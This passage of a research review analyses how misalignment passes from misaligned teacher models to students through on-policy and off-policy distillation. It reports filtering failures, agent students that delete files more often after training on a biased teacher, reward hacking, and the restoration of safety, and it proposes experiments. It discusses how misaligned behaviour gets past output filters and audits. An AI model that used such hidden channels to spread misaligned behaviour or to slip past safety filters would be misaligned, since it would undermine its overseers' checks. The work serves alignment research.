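The reinforcement account therefore has to rely on misaligned answers that the judge missed. It may have missed some, because the detailed rubrics that Askin and colleagues wrote for each topic and task apply only to the test questions. Their standard rubric for answers to the 240 broad prompts, which the students trained on, is a single general rubric. If the filter used it, as seems likely, it may have passed a summary that leaves out a warning or an explanation that slightly understates a risk. The human check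 and the second judge both covered answers to the test questions, so they don't show how reliable the general rubric is.

In the two-class model, a filter that misses a share $m$ of the misaligned answers leaves a push of

$$p(1-p)\left[m\log\frac{q}{p} + \log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

At $p = 5\%$ and $q = 50\%$, a filter that catches every misaligned answer leaves 22% of the unfiltered push. A filter that misses a tenth of them leaves 30%, and one that misses a quarter leaves 41%. In all three cases, training still settles at $p = q$.

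Misaligned answers that the filter missed can explain the result only if training on mildly misaligned answers leads the student to give obviously misaligned ones in the test. At least 34% of the student's test answers counted as misaligned, which required a score below 30, and the filter would have caught most answers that bad during training. Emergent misalignment makes it conceivable that milder answers could have this effect, but the effect would have to appear about as quickly as it does when openly harmful answers are kept in training.

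Filtering whole answers also can't test whether the teacher reinforces misaligned parts of the answers that are kept. Suppose a student model gives a runner nine sensible suggestions and one careless remark about painkillers. The judge might score the answer at 75 and keep it, and the teacher could then reward the words in that remark.

### How much of the difference could be chance?

With 4,800 test answers per student and a misalignment rate of 39%, the standard error from sampling is

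$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{4800}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two students would have a standard error of about one point. If the filtering rates average over 12 students, as the headline rates do, those errors fall to about 0.2 and 0.3 points. Differences of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 points are small by either standard.

Chance affects training as well as the sampling of test answers. Retraining the student with another random seed would change its initial adapter weights and the answers it samples, but Askin and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between seeds. As a rough substitute, we can treat the three models as three repeats of one experiment, which gives an average difference of +0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +1.9. These results would be hard to reconcile with a filter that lowered the final rate by five points.

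The misalignment rates for unfiltered students differ more between parts of the paper than they do from the rates for filtered students. In the filtering comparison, the unfiltered students are about two points below their headline rates on all three models, partly because this comparison used only a learning rate of 0.0001, while the headline rates come from the best of six learning rates. Comparing the filtered Llama students with the headline rate would wrongly suggest that the filter helped a little.

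Testing only one learning rate also limits what the comparison can show about how quickly misalignment transfers. If the rate had been low enough that the students' misalignment was still rising after three epochs, a slower rise in the filtered student would have stood out.

### Filters on teacher-written data

Filters have also failed when the teacher writes the training text, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiment with number sequences. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found something similar in agents, models that act by calling tools, such as commands to archive or delete a file.

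The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was fine-tuned on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. It then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. A keyword filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe". A student built on the same base model was then trained by supervised fine-tuning on only the remaining plans.

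Dang and colleagues tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, that allowed both destructive and reversible actions. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. As a second filter, Qwen2.5-14B audited each remaining plan for any hint of disposal and found only one more to remove. The students trained after this audit chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of trials.

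Part of the effect came from the form of the teacher's plans, which were brief and went straight to one action. Students that copied this habit sometimes acted destructively because they didn't investigate first. To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks, but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. Its students chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a longer test, where agents could look up information before acting and their commands took effect, 33.9% of the biased students' episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the reversible teacher's students and 6.4% for the original model.

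These results depend heavily on the training seed. The three students behind the 35.5% average chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. The 8.8% rate rose to 27.8% after the single plan that the auditor had flagged was removed, although that plan is very unlikely to have been making the student safer. Seeds may matter less in on-policy distillation, since the three filtering comparisons of Askin and colleagues agree closely, but the agent results show that one run per condition is a weak basis for judging a filter.

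The agent experiment also suggests that filtering can itself pass on information about the teacher. The keyword filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans in the three runs, but at least 397 of the control teachers' plans. Fewer plans survived for tasks on which the teacher was more destructive, so the tasks that remain may reveal something about the teacher even if each plan looks harmless. Across the three runs, the fewer plans survived, the more destructive the student was.

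Dang and colleagues caution that a strongly biased teacher would lose more plans to the filter and also pass on more bias, which could produce the same ordering. With larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the students still became more destructive, so the transfer doesn't require heavy filtering.

Askin and colleagues cite a further case from MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 work on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating a test instead of doing the task. Removing episodes with reward hacking from the training data didn't remove the misalignment that followed.

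Neither case predicts what a filter would do in on-policy distillation, because the teacher wrote the text in both, and its choice of words remains after filtering. The Spanish experiment of Piskorz and colleagues showed how much the source of the text can matter. Unlike the earlier failures, the filtering test shows that transfer still happens after filtering even when the student writes all the text.

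## What happens when the data or the teacher is changed?

Askin and colleagues also ran experiments that changed the prompts, the source of the answers or the teacher. Only the mathematics runs and some of the runs with aligned teachers used on-policy distillation. The others used off-policy distillation with the teacher's full distribution at every position, so they are less direct evidence about the two accounts.

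### Mathematics prompts

In the mathematics runs, Llama students trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset instead of the 240 general prompts. Solving an algebra problem gives little opportunity for harmful advice. Each of the four teachers had learned to give either bad advice or bad critiques, in either medicine or sports, and the test covered the same four combinations. The untrained model gave misaligned answers on 6.7% of the test, compared with 83.3% for the teachers.

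| Method | Rate after general prompts (%) | Rate after mathematics (%) | Rise with mathematics as a share of the rise with general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6 | 25.6 | 37% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 | 29% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 | 39% |

The mathematics students ended up far less misaligned than the general-prompt students, even though they trained on more text. They trained on up to 7,500 rollouts in one epoch, about twice the 3,600 that the general-prompt students trained on over three epochs. Each mathematics answer could also be four times as long.

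Reinforcement does not easily explain the rise from 6.7% to 24.5% under on-policy distillation. If an aligned student gave harmful advice in one mathematics answer in 10,000, it would probably do so at most once in 7,500 rollouts. In the two-class model, the push at that rate is about 150 times weaker than at 5%. The shift account predicts some rise even from training on mathematics.

Reinforcement could still be the explanation if the teachers score confident but careless solutions higher than careful ones. Untruthful answers count as misaligned too, and a model of this size gets many competition problems wrong. Training could therefore reinforce the student's own careless solutions, and that habit could spread to medical advice. Nobody has checked whether these teachers score wrong solutions higher than right ones.

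A more basic problem is that the experiment lacks a control with a fine-tuned but harmless teacher. Mathematics training alone can weaken a model's safety. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model of 1.7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. That test measures compliance with harmful requests, not bad answers to innocent questions, but it shows that a rise of this size doesn't require a misaligned teacher.

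The untrained model can't be the control teacher because it is identical to the student at the start, so every token would have an advantage of zero. A teacher fine-tuned on the good answers to the same medical and sports prompts would work better, but it might be safer than the untrained model and so hide some of the damage. A teacher fine-tuned on something neutral, such as recipes, would avoid that problem.

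The differences between teachers don't show which explanation is right either. Under on-policy distillation on mathematics, the advice teachers' students averaged 26.1% and the critique teachers' students 22.9%. The advice teachers' students also had the higher average with general prompts, but they had the lower average under supervised fine-tuning on mathematics.

The gap between 24.5% and 67.2% fits both accounts. The student has few chances to write something harmful in mathematics, so the reinforcement account predicts a small effect. Askin and colleagues suggest this lack of opportunity as a likely explanation. They also suggest that mathematics produces fewer divergence tokens, which would also weaken a broader shift towards the teacher.

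A similar drop occurred under supervised fine-tuning and off-policy distillation. In both methods, the teacher wrote the text, a filter removed misaligned answers, and the student sampled nothing during training. Most of the gap can therefore arise without reinforcement of the student's own answers. On-policy distillation lost the largest share, so reinforcement may contribute on the general prompts, but four teachers with one student each are too few to rely on a difference between 29% and 37%.

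### Frozen answers from the aligned student

If misaligned answers lead to more misaligned answers, the transfer should weaken when the student can't write new ones. In an off-policy experiment, Askin and colleagues sampled answers to the general prompts once from the untrained, aligned model. They then trained students on this fixed text for three epochs to match the misaligned teacher's full distributions.

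Students trained on frozen student text became about as misaligned as students trained on teacher-written text. With summarization teachers, for example, the misalignment rates for Llama were 19.8% with frozen student text and 18.6% with teacher text. For Qwen, they were 20.6% and 20.5%. Summarization teachers pass on the least misalignment of any group, so these rates don't show how large the effect is with other teachers.

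The feedback loop is therefore unnecessary in off-policy distillation. But full distributions give the student information that on-policy students never received. Suppose that at some point in an answer to the runner with a sore knee, the student gives "sprint" a probability of 0.1% and the teacher gives it 20%. Off-policy distillation pushes that word's score (its logit) up by 0.199, the difference between the two probabilities, even if no training answer contains "sprint". In on-policy distillation with sampled-token scores, the average push is about 0.0055, roughly 36 times weaker, and part of it comes from the rare times the student writes the word.

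A closer test would keep the student's text fixed and use sampled-token scores. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* They sampled one answer per problem from the untrained student and reused those answers throughout training. The teacher's log-probabilities stayed fixed, but the student's changed at every step, so the token advantages changed too. Everything else matched ordinary on-policy distillation.

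Frozen answers gave better accuracy over the course of training than fresh ones in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 9.0% before training to 39.8% with frozen answers and 26.2% with fresh ones. The advantage was largest when the two models' lists of the 64 most likely tokens overlapped little. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to fresh answers growing long and drifting into text unfamiliar to the teacher, where its scores help less.

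The pair most like those in the misalignment experiments was R1-Distill-1.5B as student and JustRL-1.5B as teacher, because JustRL is a further-trained copy of the student. The two methods were nearly tied for this pair. Fresh answers were ahead by 1.4 points on average during training, but frozen answers were ahead by 1.4 points at the end.

These results make it plausible that on-policy distillation would still pass on misalignment if the student's answers were frozen. However, frozen answers did worse than fresh ones when the student was a raw base model whose first attempts were poor. Fresh sampling may matter more for behaviour the student can barely produce at the start, which might include harmful advice from an aligned model.

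### What freezing removes from each account

The frozen version has a simple mathematical form. Each token contributes $A_t\nabla\log\pi_s$ to the update, where $A_t = \log\pi_T - \log\pi_s$ and the teacher is fixed. Since $\nabla A_t = -\nabla\log\pi_s$,

$$A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_s = -\nabla\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}A_t^2\Big)$$

On frozen text, training therefore minimises half the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the given tokens. The theorem on subliminal learning covers this case, so its guarantee about the student's first step applies if the other assumptions hold.

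Freezing also does less damage to reinforcement than one might expect. In the two-class model, let $p_0$ be the fixed share of misaligned answers in the frozen text, with $p$ and $q$ as before. The push on the log-odds becomes

$$p_0(1-p)\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-p_0)\,p\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Both terms are positive while $p$ is below $q$ and reach zero when the rates are equal, so training would still end at the teacher's rate. With $p_0 = 5\%$ and $q = 50\%$, the push at a student rate of 18% is 0.126 with frozen text and 0.224 with fresh answers, and the rise from 5% to 40% takes about 1.5 times as long with frozen text. Most of the push late in the rise comes from the teacher's negative scores on ordinary answers, which the frozen text still contains. If freezing the text left the final rate unchanged, that would therefore be weak evidence against reinforcement unless the experiment also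 measured how fast the rate rose.

### Correct solutions and text from other models

The teacher's text may also carry the misalignment in subtle patterns, as number sequences did in earlier work. Two off-policy experiments tested how much these patterns contribute.

In the first, Llama students trained on 2,000 MATH problems with either the teacher's filtered answers or the correct solutions supplied with the problems. Transfer was somewhat lower with the correct solutions. These solutions contain neither the teacher's wording nor its mistakes, so the transfer that remained came from the teacher's probabilities. This also weakens the idea that students learn misalignment from careless mathematics, although the teacher's full distributions could still favor wrong steps.

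In the second experiment, Askin and colleagues kept the misaligned teacher and had different models write the answers to the general prompts. The test covered advice and critique in medicine and finance.

| Model that wrote the text | Students of the Qwen teachers (%) | Students of the Llama teachers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 62.4 | 58.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 59.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 60.4 |

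Text from the teacher's own model family worked best, but by at most 3.5 points. Hidden patterns in text rarely pass between unrelated models, so if they were the main route, text from another family should have worked much worse.

However, each model that wrote the texts had been through the same misaligning training as the teacher, so all the texts could share mild faults that a reader or filter would miss. The frozen answers from the aligned model are a cleaner test because that model had never trained on bad answers.

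### Swapping teachers and data

Askin and colleagues tested whether the pattern of misbehaviour depends on the teacher's scores or on the text by pairing each of two teachers with each of two sources of text, again off-policy. In one Llama experiment, one model had learned to give bad medical advice and the other to write bad critiques about finance. Each model served as the teacher once for its own text and once for the other's text, always on the general prompts.

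| Teacher | Writer of the text | Medical advice (%) | Finance critique (%) | Medical summaries (%) | Finance advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Medical advice | 85.8 | 42.2 | 18.0 | 63.5 |
| Medical advice | Finance critique | 85.8 | 42.0 | 12.2 | 58.8 |
| Finance critique | Medical advice | 35.5 | 54.2 | 26.5 | 48.2 |
| Finance critique | Finance critique | 31.3 | 65.5 | 31.0 | 46.0 |

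When the medical-advice model was the teacher and also wrote the training text, the student gave bad answers most often on medical advice (85.8%), and it gave bad financial advice too. With the same teacher but text written by the finance-critique model, the rate of bad answers was unchanged for medical advice and about six points lower for summaries.

When the finance-critique model was the teacher and the medical-advice model wrote the text, the student's rate on finance critiques rose to 54.2%, while its medical-advice rate was only 35.5%. The medical-advice model's text therefore did not restore the first pattern. The text did make some difference, since the rate on finance critiques rose further to 65.5% when the finance-critique model also wrote the text.

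Swapping the text changed a rate by about 4 points on average across the four columns, while swapping the teacher changed it by about 24. Other pairs showed the same pattern, but it was weaker when the two teachers were similar. For example, when one Qwen teacher was trained on medical tutoring and another on finance tutoring, students of either teacher gave misaligned answers to more than half of the medical tutoring questions.

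In both accounts, the teacher's scores steer the student, so neither predicts that the pattern would follow the text. The crossed runs are mainly evidence against the idea that patterns hidden in teacher-written text cause the transfer, an idea that on-policy distillation already rules out.

### Aligned teachers and misaligned students

The same methods can also reverse misalignment. Askin and colleagues distilled the original aligned model into students that direct fine-tuning had made misaligned. When training used the general prompts, supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and off-policy distillation all brought the Llama and OLMo students' misalignment rates close to those of the models before any fine-tuning.

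In a harder off-policy version, the training text was 800 of the harmful answers that had originally misaligned the student, along with their prompts. The aligned teacher gave its full distribution at every position. The results below are averages over four students and over medical and financial advice and critique. The comparison runs that used general prompts also appear to be off-policy.

| Student | Before (%) | After, general prompts (%) | After, harmful text (%) |
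|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A student can therefore become safe while training only on harmful answers, because the teacher's probabilities favor other answers. Llama's 3.3% is the more reliable figure for harmful text, because all five of Qwen's published figures in that row (one for each student and their average) are identical to Llama's figures for general prompts, which suggests a copying error.

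The 0.4% for Llama also seems low next to the untrained Llama model's rate of 6.7% in the mathematics runs, since a student that imitates the untrained model shouldn't end up much safer than it. Both tests include medical questions, but the first also covers finance and the second covers sports. For both figures to be right, the untrained model would have to misbehave on about 13% of the sports questions and almost none of the medical ones.

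If the untrained student's rate of misaligned answers is really below 1%, reinforcement of those answers becomes a less plausible explanation. In the two-class model with a teacher at 50%, a student that starts at 0.4% gets only about a sixth of the push towards misaligned answers that it would get at 5%. The rise in misaligned answers in the mathematics runs would also be larger than it appears.

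### Why reversal is nearly complete

Misaligned teachers passed on only about four-fifths of their misalignment, whereas aligned teachers removed nearly all of the misalignment from misaligned students. A limit on what the adapter can learn is unlikely to explain the difference, because the student's new low-rank correction has to reproduce the teacher's correction in the first case and cancel a correction of the same rank in the second.

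Askin and colleagues suggest that extensive safety training before the experiment makes narrow misalignment easy to undo, and that the general prompts may convey aligned behaviour better than misaligned behaviour. The first suggestion fits their finding that direct fine-tuning on good answers of almost any single type also brought misalignment close to zero. But in a test on a small synthetic model, adding one steering vector to the aligned model changed most of its answers to the "misaligned" variant, while subtracting the vector from the misaligned model only partly restored the aligned answers. Since neither variant was harmful and the model had seen both in pretraining, this result may not apply to safety-trained assistants.

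The faster reversal may have a simpler explanation, based on the two-class model. A student that misbehaves 75% of the time gives the teacher plenty of aligned and misaligned answers to score. If its aligned teacher misbehaves 6.7% of the time, the first push on the student's log-odds of misbehaving is about 0.70. The push is 0.27 when the student starts at 6.7% and the teacher is at 83.3%. This can't be the full explanation, because reversal was also nearly complete in supervised fine-tuning, where the student samples nothing during training.

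Percentages near zero also exaggerate the asymmetry. Suppose the untrained model's rate were 0.2% and a student starting at 75.3% closed 80% of the distance to it in log-odds. The student would end at 0.9%, which looks like full recovery even though a fifth of the distance remains. Reporting log-odds, or the judge's average alignment scores, would make the two directions easier to compare.

### Does the restored safety last?

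A rate near zero immediately after training doesn't show how stable the recovery is. Shang and colleagues tested stability for a related kind of transfer. They distilled SafeLM-1.7B, a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining from rewritten web pages and refusals, into ordinary models. They then fine-tuned each student on GSM8K for one epoch and measured compliance with harmful requests before and after.

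| Model of 1.7 billion parameters | Compliance before (%) | Compliance after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Student, on-policy | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Student, off-policy | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Ordinary safety training, no distillation | 2.6 | 14.2 |

All five models looked safe before the mathematics training, but their robustness differed greatly. The students that Askin and colleagues restored could also look safe and be easy to corrupt again. Those students had an ordinary aligned model as their teacher, so the fourth row is the closest comparison.

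Shang and colleagues also found that, where the original model would have written harmful words, on-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words much more than off-policy distillation did. This fits the idea that the teacher corrects what the student itself tends to write. A misaligned student often writes harmful text, so these corrections should be strong in reversal and weak when a misaligned teacher trains an aligned student.

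The protection was limited. When a tenth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, the on-policy student complied with 51.0% of harmful requests, compared with 57.4% for the model without distillation. When a fifth or more was harmful, the student no longer did better than that model. The safety-pretrained model complied with only 23.2% of harmful requests when a fifth of the data was harmful.

Some safety also passed to Llama models from a teacher in a different model family. After the mathematics training, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters complied with 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for the same model with ordinary safety training. Shang and colleagues used prompts about safety and compared distributions over many tokens, so the student could learn safe responses directly. Their result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's failure to find subliminal learning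 between different base models.

These experiments differ from those on misalignment. The on-policy loss covered the student's most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one. A second loss, with 30% of the weight, trained the student directly on ordinary instructions and safety examples. Training also used opposite directions of the KL divergence for on-policy and off-policy students, so the gap between 5.2% and 15.5% isn't due to the source of the text alone.

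### Direction and amount

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of transfer, while the data control the amount. The claim about direction is well supported for off-policy distillation. Students became more misaligned when trained on harmless text with a misaligned teacher, and less misaligned when trained on harmful text with an aligned one. When the text changed, the pattern of misbehaviour still mostly followed the teacher. The evidence is weaker for on-policy distillation, because the student's own text changes as it trains and nobody has tested each teacher on the same frozen sets of student text using sampled-token scores.

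The amount of misalignment passed on depends on the teacher as well as the text. On the same general prompts, tutoring teachers passed on far more misalignment than summarization teachers did. The text also somewhat affected the pattern of misalignment, as seen in the finance-critique students.

A gate could also fit either account. Under reinforcement, it would be the share of the student's answers that contain something harmful. Under the shift account, it would be how much the teacher's scores on ordinary text differ from the student's. The mathematics and general prompts probably differ in both respects, as well as in subject, number and length of answers, so comparing them can't show which of the two limits the transfer.

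## Which experiments could tell the two explanations apart?

Most of the evidence so far is misalignment rates measured at the end of training, and both explanations can produce the same final rate. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change which rollouts or scores the student learns from and track the misalignment rate during training.

### What misaligned rollouts contribute

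Both accounts make claims about what misaligned rollouts contribute, so that contribution needs a definition. Let $R_{\text{all}}$ be the student's final misalignment rate after ordinary training, $R_{\text{al}}$ the rate after training only on aligned rollouts, and $R_{\text{mis}}$ the rate after training only on misaligned ones. $R_0$ is the rate after the same training with a harmless teacher. Two shares then describe the misaligned rollouts:

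$$\text{removal share} = \frac{R_{\text{all}} - R_{\text{al}}}{R_{\text{all}} - R_0}, \qquad \text{stand-alone share} = \frac{R_{\text{mis}} - R_0}{R_{\text{all}} - R_0}$$

The removal share measures how much of the effect is lost without the misaligned rollouts, and the stand-alone share measures how much of it they produce alone. If the effects of different rollouts added up, the two shares would be equal, and the stand-alone shares of the misaligned and aligned rollouts would sum to one.

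The stand-alone shares of the aligned and misaligned rollouts need not add up to 100%, because either kind could be enough on its own. Suppose the harmless teacher's student ends at 5% misalignment, the ordinary student at 40%, the aligned-only student at 38% and the misaligned-only student at 30%. Removing the misaligned rollouts then eliminates only 6% of the effect (their removal share), even though they produce 71% of it on their own (their stand-alone share). The aligned rollouts have a stand-alone share of 94%, so the two stand-alone shares add up to 166%. The sum could also fall well below 100% if each kind of rollout needed the other.

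In the two-class model, filtered and unfiltered students end at the same rate but reach it at different speeds. Researchers should therefore compare both the final rates and the number of updates each student needs to reach, say, half of the final rise.

Both explanations could also be partly right. A student that starts at a 5% misalignment rate samples about 60 misaligned answers in the first epoch. Reinforcing those answers could make the student more misaligned on topics they didn't cover, as in emergent misalignment, because harmful answers on different topics rely on some of the same weights. To detect this, researchers could list the topics of the misaligned answers and test the student on other topics.

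The two processes could also happen in sequence. The teacher's scores on harmless text might first raise a very low misalignment rate to a few per cent, producing enough misaligned answers for reinforcement to have an effect. In that case, a filter that ran only in the first 50 updates would do little, while one that started later would slow the rise in misalignment.

### Training on selected rollouts

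The most direct experiment trains four groups of students from the same starting weights, with the same teachers and prompts. One group trains on all rollouts, one only on aligned rollouts and one only on misaligned rollouts. The fourth trains on the rollouts left after randomly deleting as many for each prompt as the filter removed from the aligned-only group at the same update. Without this matching, the aligned-only and random-deletion groups would also differ in their mix of prompts, since some prompts draw far more misaligned answers than others.

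The filter that Askin and colleagues used would discard 180 to 240 of the 1,200 rollouts in an epoch. In batches of eight, the full set gives 150 updates and the filtered set 120 to 128. The discarded rollouts would give only 23 to 30 updates, and many of them are probably incoherent or merely careless. If 60 of the 1,200 are clearly misaligned, they fill seven or eight batches. A comparison between eight updates and 120 would reveal very little, so the experiment needs two sizes:

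- In the large comparison, every group gets 1,200 rollouts per epoch. The aligned-only group has to sample about 1,410 to 1,500 answers to find that many. The misaligned-only group has to sample 24,000 at a 5% rate, though fewer as its rate rises.
- In the small comparison, students train on 60 misaligned rollouts or on 60 aligned rollouts that answer the same prompts.

The 120 to 180 discarded answers that are not clearly misaligned belong in neither group. Another run could remove only these answers to test whether mild faults matter.

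Suppose the student misbehaves $p = 5\%$ of the time and the teacher $q = 50\%$. Under the two-class model, the average misaligned rollout then pushes the student's log-odds of misbehaving up by $(1-p)\log\frac{q}{p} = 2.19$, about 68 times more than the average ordinary rollout, which pushes them up by $p\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = 0.032$. Under the shift account, the push towards the teacher is proportional to the squared advantages, so if these averaged three times as much in misaligned rollouts, the push would be about three times as strong.

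The optimiser could reduce this contrast. AdamW partly compensates for small gradients, so a 68-fold difference in gradients might produce a much smaller difference in movement. A second set of runs with plain gradient descent would help.

Perfect filtering also leaves a loophole, because the teacher's low scores on ordinary answers still raise the probability of misaligned ones. Most of this leftover push disappears if the training code subtracts from each advantage its average over everything the student might have written at that position:

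$$A'_t = A_t - \sum_v \pi_s(v)\,A(v)$$

Computing the average requires the teacher's full distribution, but the update still credits only the sampled token. In unfiltered training the subtraction changes nothing on average. With a perfect filter, the leftover push in the two-class model becomes

$$p^2(1-p)\,\big[\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,p\big]$$

At $p = 5\%$ and $q = 50\%$ this is 0.007, compared with 0.030 before the subtraction and 0.140 without a filter. The rise from 5% to 40% would take about eight times as long as in unfiltered training, so three filtered epochs would have about the same effect as 0.4 of one unfiltered epoch.

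On most harmless tokens the student and teacher nearly agree and the average score is close to zero, so subtracting it hardly weakens a shift towards the teacher through shared weights. If filtered students trained with centred scores still became about as misaligned as unfiltered ones, reinforcement of sampled answers could explain little of the transfer.

Researchers could track the rate of misaligned answers closely without sampling 4,800 test answers after every update. They could prepare a few hundred test questions, each with one harmful and one safe answer, and compute the probability the student gives to each answer after every update. They could then sample 480 answers from the student after every tenth update, for a total of 21,600 per student over 450 updates. At a true rate of 20%, each sample of 480 would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

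### Varying the starting rate and the number of rollouts

Reinforcement should depend heavily on how many misaligned answers the student samples at the start. Researchers could vary this number by sampling a large pool of answers from the student and filling each batch with a chosen share $f$ of misaligned ones. They should keep the prompts and the student's weights fixed, because prompts that invite more harmful answers may also make teacher and student disagree more on harmless ones. The push in the two-class model then has the same form as for frozen answers, but with $f$ in place of $p_0$. If the student starts out giving misaligned answers 5% of the time and the teacher gives them 50% of the time, the push is 0.03 with no misaligned rollouts, 0.05 with 1%, 0.14 with 5% and 0.46 with 20%. The shift account predicts a much weaker dependence on $f$, which researchers could calculate in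 advance from the squared advantages of each kind of rollout.

Changing the number of rollouts per update would test whether the transfer depends on chance sampling of misaligned answers. A student that starts with a 0.1% misalignment rate has a 30% chance of sampling no misaligned answer in its first 1,200 rollouts. If reinforcement drives the transfer, repeated runs with eight rollouts per update should therefore differ greatly, because the misalignment rate can rise sharply early in some runs and late in others. With 80 per update, nearly every run would sample some misaligned answers in the first epoch, and the runs should become more alike. If a broader shift drives the transfer, runs should look similar with either number of rollouts, since every rollout carries some of the signal.

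An even cleaner test would use a trait that the student never shows. Piskorz and colleagues found little on-policy transfer of Spanish, but their teacher was a larger model following an instruction. To better match the misalignment experiments, the teacher would be a copy of the student fine-tuned to write Spanish, and it would score only the tokens that the student samples.

Another experiment could use on-policy distillation to repeat a test from *Beyond Owls* (2026), which reports that subliminal learning can transfer learned capabilities. In that test, the teacher learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random neural network with 420 parameters, and the student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. An untrained student could produce the network's outputs only by chance, and ordinary prompts don't involve this task. If the student learned the skill on-policy,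 reinforcement would therefore be a very unlikely explanation.

### Positive scores, negative scores and the loss of caution

A third possible explanation, the suppression-of-caution hypothesis, is that the student loses the cautious wording that made its answers safe. Aligned answers contain warnings, qualifications and advice to see a professional. A teacher that has learned from bad answers probably gives such wording a low probability, so training would make it rarer. For example, the student might at first tell the runner with the sore knee, "You can run on it if the pain is mild, but stop and see a doctor if it swells." Without its second half, this answer becomes risky advice. Under this hypothesis, the student doesn't need to sample a misaligned answer for training to make its advice harmful, and the harm doesn't need to spread through shared weights.

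The hypothesis fits the filtering result, because a judge passes cautious answers and the teacher can still penalise their caution. It also fits the weak transfer from mathematics problems, whose solutions contain few warnings. But some misaligned answers, such as advice that new investors put all their money into one sector, do more than leave out a warning. Losing caution might also make many good answers mediocre without lowering their scores below the 30-point threshold.

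The best evidence for such a process comes from mathematics. In *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) used one model as both student and teacher, but showed the teacher a correct solution. In one example, the student interrupts itself with "Wait", and the teacher's scores penalised the words of doubt. Training on such scores shortened answers and improved accuracy on the training problems, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks stayed about the same. Reversing the sign of the scores made the answers grow until they hit the 28,000-token limit, and accuracy collapsed. Token scores can evidently change how tentative a model sounds. Nobody seems to have tested whether misaligned teachers remove safety warnings in this way.

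To test all three explanations, researchers could train some students only on positive token advantages and others only on negative ones, setting the rest to zero. In the two-class example, positive scores on misaligned answers provide 78% of the initial push, so the reinforcement account predicts that positive advantages alone would transfer most of the misalignment. The caution account predicts that negative advantages would be enough and that positive ones would do little.

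The shift account predicts some transfer from either half. If $A_t \approx g_t^\top\delta$, as in the earlier derivation, and $A_t^+$ is the advantage with negative values set to zero, then

$$\delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t^+ g_t\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (A_t^+)^2\Big] \ge 0$$

The same holds for the negative half, so either half alone moves the student towards the teacher's weights. The half with the larger squares moves it further.

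The main confound is that training on only the positive or only the negative scores changes a model whoever the teacher is. Positive scores make the student repeat what it already writes, while negative scores spread probability over other tokens. Ding and Zhang found large effects using fixed scores and no teacher. Each kind of training therefore needs to be compared with training on scores of the same sign from a harmless teacher.

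A narrower test would stop training from penalizing warnings. A judge could mark the warnings in each rollout, and the training code could set negative advantages there to zero. For comparison, other students would have negative advantages of the same total size set to zero elsewhere in their answers. If the transfer stopped only in the students whose warnings were protected, the caution hypothesis would have strong support. Researchers should also count warnings throughout training, because if the hypothesis is right, they must disappear before the misalignment rate rises.

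### One score per answer

Crediting every token with the sum of the answer's token advantages, instead of its own advantage, wouldn't separate the two explanations. If the transfer comes from reinforcing whole misaligned answers, the student shouldn't need a separate score for every token. But the exact on-policy gradient already has this summed form, and it moves the student towards the teacher in the same way. The change would mostly add noise. If the advantages of different tokens are independent, an answer of 256 tokens could need up to 256 times as many rollouts for the same precision, or 307,200 instead of 1,200.

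*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning, distillation that credits each token with its own score, and distillation that adds the scores of later tokens all push on a candidate token $v$ by $\pi_s(v)[f(v) - \bar{f}]$. They differ only in $f$, which is the chance of a correct answer in reinforcement learning, the token's own score in the first kind of distillation, and a sum of scores in the second.

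A more informative version would replace the teacher with a judge that gives every misaligned answer a reward of $\log\frac{q}{p}$ and every other answer $\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's rates of misaligned answers on the training prompts. If the student's rate is 5% and the teacher's is 50%, the rewards are +2.30 and −0.64. This turns the two-class model into a training method that takes nothing from the teacher except its rate of misaligned answers. If students trained this way became misaligned as fast as ordinary students and on the same tasks, reinforcement alone would be enough to explain the effect. The shift account predicts that their misalignment would rise more slowly or not at all.

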